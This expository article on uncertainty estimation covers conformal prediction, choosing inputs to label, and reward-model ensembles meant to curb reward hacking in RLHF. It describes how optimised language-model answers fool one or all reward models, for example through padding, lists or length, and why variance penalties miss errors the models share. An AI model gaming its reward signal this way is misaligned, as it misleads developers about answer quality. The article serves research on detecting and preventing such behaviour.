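Disagreement missed many of the bad forecasts because the networks agreed on them. Under the shift, using disagreement to decide when to use the planner was worse than always using it. The error classifier had learned from the network's large errors on training data and took the forecast as input, so it could detect signs of error such as a trajectory that leaves the road.

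The disagreement score detected large errors with 83% accuracy and the classifier with 85%, yet disagreement had nearly twice the average error. Accuracy can hide such a difference because it counts a one-metre miss and a ten-metre miss equally. The results for disagreement were also very sensitive to how the researchers measured it, so a better measure might have closed some of the gap.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

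Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guarantee. One scores $n$ held-out calibration examples and takes the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score as the threshold. With 99 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 95th smallest score, and the next example will score at or below it with a probability of at least 95%.

The guarantee holds for any predictor and any distribution, as long as the new example and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new example is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and 95 of those are at or below the threshold.

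The threshold's guarantee depends on the score. If the score measures uncertainty, the threshold flags at most 5% of familiar inputs on average. It doesn't limit the error rate among the inputs that pass or guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs it will catch. If the score is the size of the predictor's error, the threshold gives an interval around each prediction that contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

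That 95% is an average over inputs. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and their intervals always contain the true value, while the other 10% are hard and their intervals contain it half the time. Overall coverage is 95%, as promised, but coverage on the hard inputs is only 50%.

Shift breaks the coverage guarantee by changing the proportion of hard inputs. If half the inputs in use are hard, coverage falls to 75%, even though the predictor, the intervals and the relation between inputs and outputs haven't changed. Under covariate shift, weighting each calibration example by the ratio of its input's new density to its old density can restore coverage. But that ratio is rarely known, and no weighting helps if the calibration set has no examples of the new kind of input.

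### Choosing what to label

Labelling the inputs with the highest total uncertainty wastes labels on noise. In the earlier example with 1,000 training points, the total score was 0.56 at the crowded input where the classes tie and 0.46 at the sparse input. A learner that uses the total would label the crowded input, which already has the equivalent of 177 labels. One more label there would reduce the variance of the local average by about 0.000008, whereas one more at the sparse input would reduce it by about 0.018, over 2,000 times as much. The epistemic score is 0.06 at the crowded input and 0.36 at the sparse one, so a learner that uses it would label the sparse input.

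A high aleatoric score can still be a reason to check existing labels. Kotelevskii and colleagues note that regions with high scores may contain wrongly labelled examples.

Choosing inputs to label by their low density has the opposite problem. The input with the lowest density is the one least like the others, so its label is informative about few of them. In a large collection of scans, it may well be a blank image or a photograph of the scanner room. A label's value also depends on how many future inputs it will help with.

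Suppose region A will receive 10% of future inputs and has ten labels, while region B will receive 0.01% and has one. If the labels are equally noisy in both, adding one to a region with $n$ labels lowers the variance of its average in proportion to $1/n-1/(n+1)$. Weighted by each region's share of future inputs, this reduction is about 18 times as large in A, but choosing by density score would put the next label in B. Multiplying the epistemic score by the density of the inputs expected in use can correct for this. If mistakes on rare inputs are especially harmful, those inputs should get more weight.

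Spread avoids the blank scans only if the models happen to agree about them, and it can also miss regions where the model is wrong. Lahlou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to points at the two ends of an interval. In the middle, the true function lay far outside the uncertainty band. After they refitted the model with five extra points, its standard deviation was close to zero everywhere, so choosing new points by standard deviation would not have favoured the middle. The model family was wrong for this function, and variance doesn't measure that kind of error. An error predictor trained to relate the Gaussian process's variances to its actual errors did mark the middle as uncertain.

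Even a correct epistemic score doesn't show that the available data would reduce it, as Young's value of an observation makes clear.

Ensemble disagreement did no better than random choice at selecting which comparisons to label for reward models, which predict how much people would like a language model's answer. Gleave and Irving reported this in a 2022 study, which *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites. They also found that the estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's error.

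### What a search does to a score

Developers can use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many sampled answers (best-of-$n$), or to train the language model to produce answers that score well, which is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the reward rises but the answers don't get better, researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

Picking the answer with the highest score tends to select an overrated one, even if the reward model's errors average to zero over all answers. Suppose all the candidate answers are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The selected answer is then nearly always overrated, by an average of 1.5 with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

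A search that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward favours answers whose quality is overestimated and whose uncertainty is underestimated. Here are three answers scored by three reward models, where the penalised reward is the mean score minus half the variance.

| Answer | Rewards | Mean | Variance | Penalised reward | Lowest reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, a good answer | 6, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
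| Q, fools one model | 4, 5, 15 | 8.0 | 24.67 | −4.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| R, fools all three | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3.0 |

The mean selects Q. If P and Q are the only candidates, the penalty corrects this mistake and selects P. If R is added, the penalty selects R, which is worse than Q. Scoring each candidate by its lowest reward also selects R. A penalty weight between 0.042 and 0.15 would have selected P, but finding that range requires knowing the candidates' true qualities.

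A longer search is more likely to include an answer like R. If one answer in a thousand is like R, a search over 10 answers has a 1% chance of including one, and a search over 1,000 has a 63% chance.

### Shared errors and the size of the penalty

Afrin and Shihab derive how much an ensemble can help. If each of $J$ reward models has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the error of the ensemble's mean has variance

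$$v=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest-scoring of $K$ answers is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With $\sigma=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and 32 answers, the bound is 2.04 for five models and 1.86 for infinitely many. Adding models soon stops helping, because the shared part of the error doesn't average out.

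Disagreement between the models gives no information about the error they share. If every model overrates long answers by two points, their scores are the same as if long answers really were two points better and the models were right. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases.

How large should the penalty be? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common rules from one formula, in which the reward $r$ of an answer is replaced by

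$$-\beta\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

The average is over the ensemble. Here $\beta$ is usually the weight of the KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the abstention rule. The formula approaches the mean reward as $\beta$ grows and the lowest reward as $\beta$ shrinks. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, so $\beta$ would set the weight on the variance without any tuning.

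The rewards for Q are far from normally distributed. At $\beta=1$, the full formula gives Q a reward of 4.8, while the variance penalty gives it −4.3, which is lower than the reward from any of the three models. Both versions still select R.

A small ensemble also gives only a rough estimate of the variance. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error at 71% with five members. By chance, some answers will therefore look more certain than they are, and a search over many answers will tend to find them.

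### The early reward-model experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained ensembles of five much smaller ones on its preferences. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% over single reward models, or about 75% when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, taking the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation, but taking its lowest reward or penalising variance did not.

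In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and that larger penalty noticeably lowered quality.

The five members in that study all started from the same pretrained model. Gleave and Irving had suspected that a shared starting point was why their own ensembles did badly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five models from scratch with different random seeds. When they used reward models to choose the best of many summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble that did not. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as more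 cautious ways of combining them.

Even the more diverse ensembles had errors in common. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in a chat assistant's preference data, but roughly 50% of its answers after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for human preference, and became short and omitted numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes favourably. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

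### Ensembles since then

Later work mostly confirms this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the reward models are unbiased, the loss from reward hacking shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the ensemble size. If the members share a bias, the trained model converges just as reliably to the behaviour that the biased average rewards.

Mixing model families has not been enough to restrain an optimiser either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgement of four language models from different developers, one of which was the model being trained. The reward curve was smoother than with a single judge, but in long training runs the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell. The experiment did not penalise disagreement between the judges, so it does not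 show whether a penalty would have delayed the decline in accuracy.

Afrin and Shihab compared the rules directly, also on GSM8K. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. At least one answer was correct for 41% of the problems. Choosing by the mean reward gave a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 test problems. The variance penalty and the lowest reward each gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Using five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. In a separate test, the average of four reward models had about the same error variance as the average of 1.5 independent ones would have.

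This is weak evidence that the rules are equivalent, because the test was small and the language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. It does suggest that a team should look for less correlated reward models before tuning the penalty.

### Penalising distance from familiar answers

A density penalty can apply even where the reward models agree. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to compress each answer into features relevant to human preference and discard the rest. In that feature space, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues therefore reduce each answer's reward in proportion to its Mahalanobis distance from the distribution of those earlier answers.

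The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for Llama 2 7B trained this way against versions trained with other rewards. GPT-4 judged the responses to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Opponent's reward | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean | 50.9 / 35.5 / 13.6 | 57.2 / 32.3 / 10.5 |
| Ensemble, lowest reward | 45.5 / 37.8 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 33.8 / 14.9 |
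| Ensemble, variance penalty | 50.3 / 33.8 / 15.9 | 56.5 / 32.7 / 10.8 |
| Same reward model, no distance penalty | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |

The method beat every kind of ensemble, but the last row shows that the distance penalty added little on helpfulness. The penalty added more on harmlessness. Most of the advantage over the ensembles came from the new reward model, which beat the mean ensemble on helpfulness by 49.2% to 15.3% even without the penalty.

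Miao and colleagues also report that hacked answers do not stand out in this way in the features of a standard reward model, so adding a distance penalty to an existing reward model is unlikely to bring the same benefit. Any such penalty also lowers the scores of answers that are unusual because they are better.

Distance from the training data can even fall as ensemble disagreement rises. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared language models whose earlier training had been conservative to different degrees. The more conservative that training was, the closer the answers lay to the reward model's training data, but the more the reward ensemble disagreed about them. Both trends were perfectly consistent across the levels of conservatism, though not necessarily large. The paper measured distance from the centre of the training data, which is a crude proxy for density.

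Conformal intervals suffer severely from the problem with shift described above. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts such intervals around a reward model's scores and gives answers with wide intervals less influence on training. In the paper's example, a language model writes four answers to a request for a brief tip. A padded, heavily formatted answer gets a reward of 20 and a good short one gets 8. The training method compares each reward with the group's average of 9, so it pushes the model towards the padded answer and slightly away from the good one. A wide interval around the 20 would weaken the push towards the padded answer.

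They report less reward hacking on three preference datasets, so the interval widths seem useful. But the coverage guarantee requires new answers to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which come from the reward model's training distribution. Reinforcement learning moves the answers away from that distribution by design, so the guarantee stops holding.

### Doubt about the training procedure

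The spread of an ensemble reflects how much the training procedure leaves undetermined. If the procedure always produces the same function, the spread is zero, even if it was the wrong procedure to use. This is manageable for the bean sorter, because someone can plant the bean and see what grows. A reward model can't be checked this way, because its labels are people's judgements and part of the doubt is about how to interpret them.

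Suppose raters prefer the longer of two answers 60% of the time. One training procedure fits these choices directly, so its models score longer answers higher. Another treats the preference for length as a rater bias and corrects for it, so its models don't. Ten models trained with the same procedure will agree on whether longer answers are better, so the spread of their scores won't reveal that the answer depends on the procedure. More labels from the same raters wouldn't show which procedure is right. Aleatoric uncertainty doesn't reveal the problem either, because it measures how much the raters' choices vary, and raters can share a bias.

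Developers try to convey what they want from a reward model through the data, the architecture and the loss function, so a good uncertainty score would include doubt about how to interpret those choices. Eisenstein and colleagues made their ensembles more useful by varying only the pretraining seed. An ensemble could also vary the architecture, the loss and the assumptions about raters. Someone would still have to decide which training procedures are plausible and how much weight each deserves, because the preference data can't determine either.
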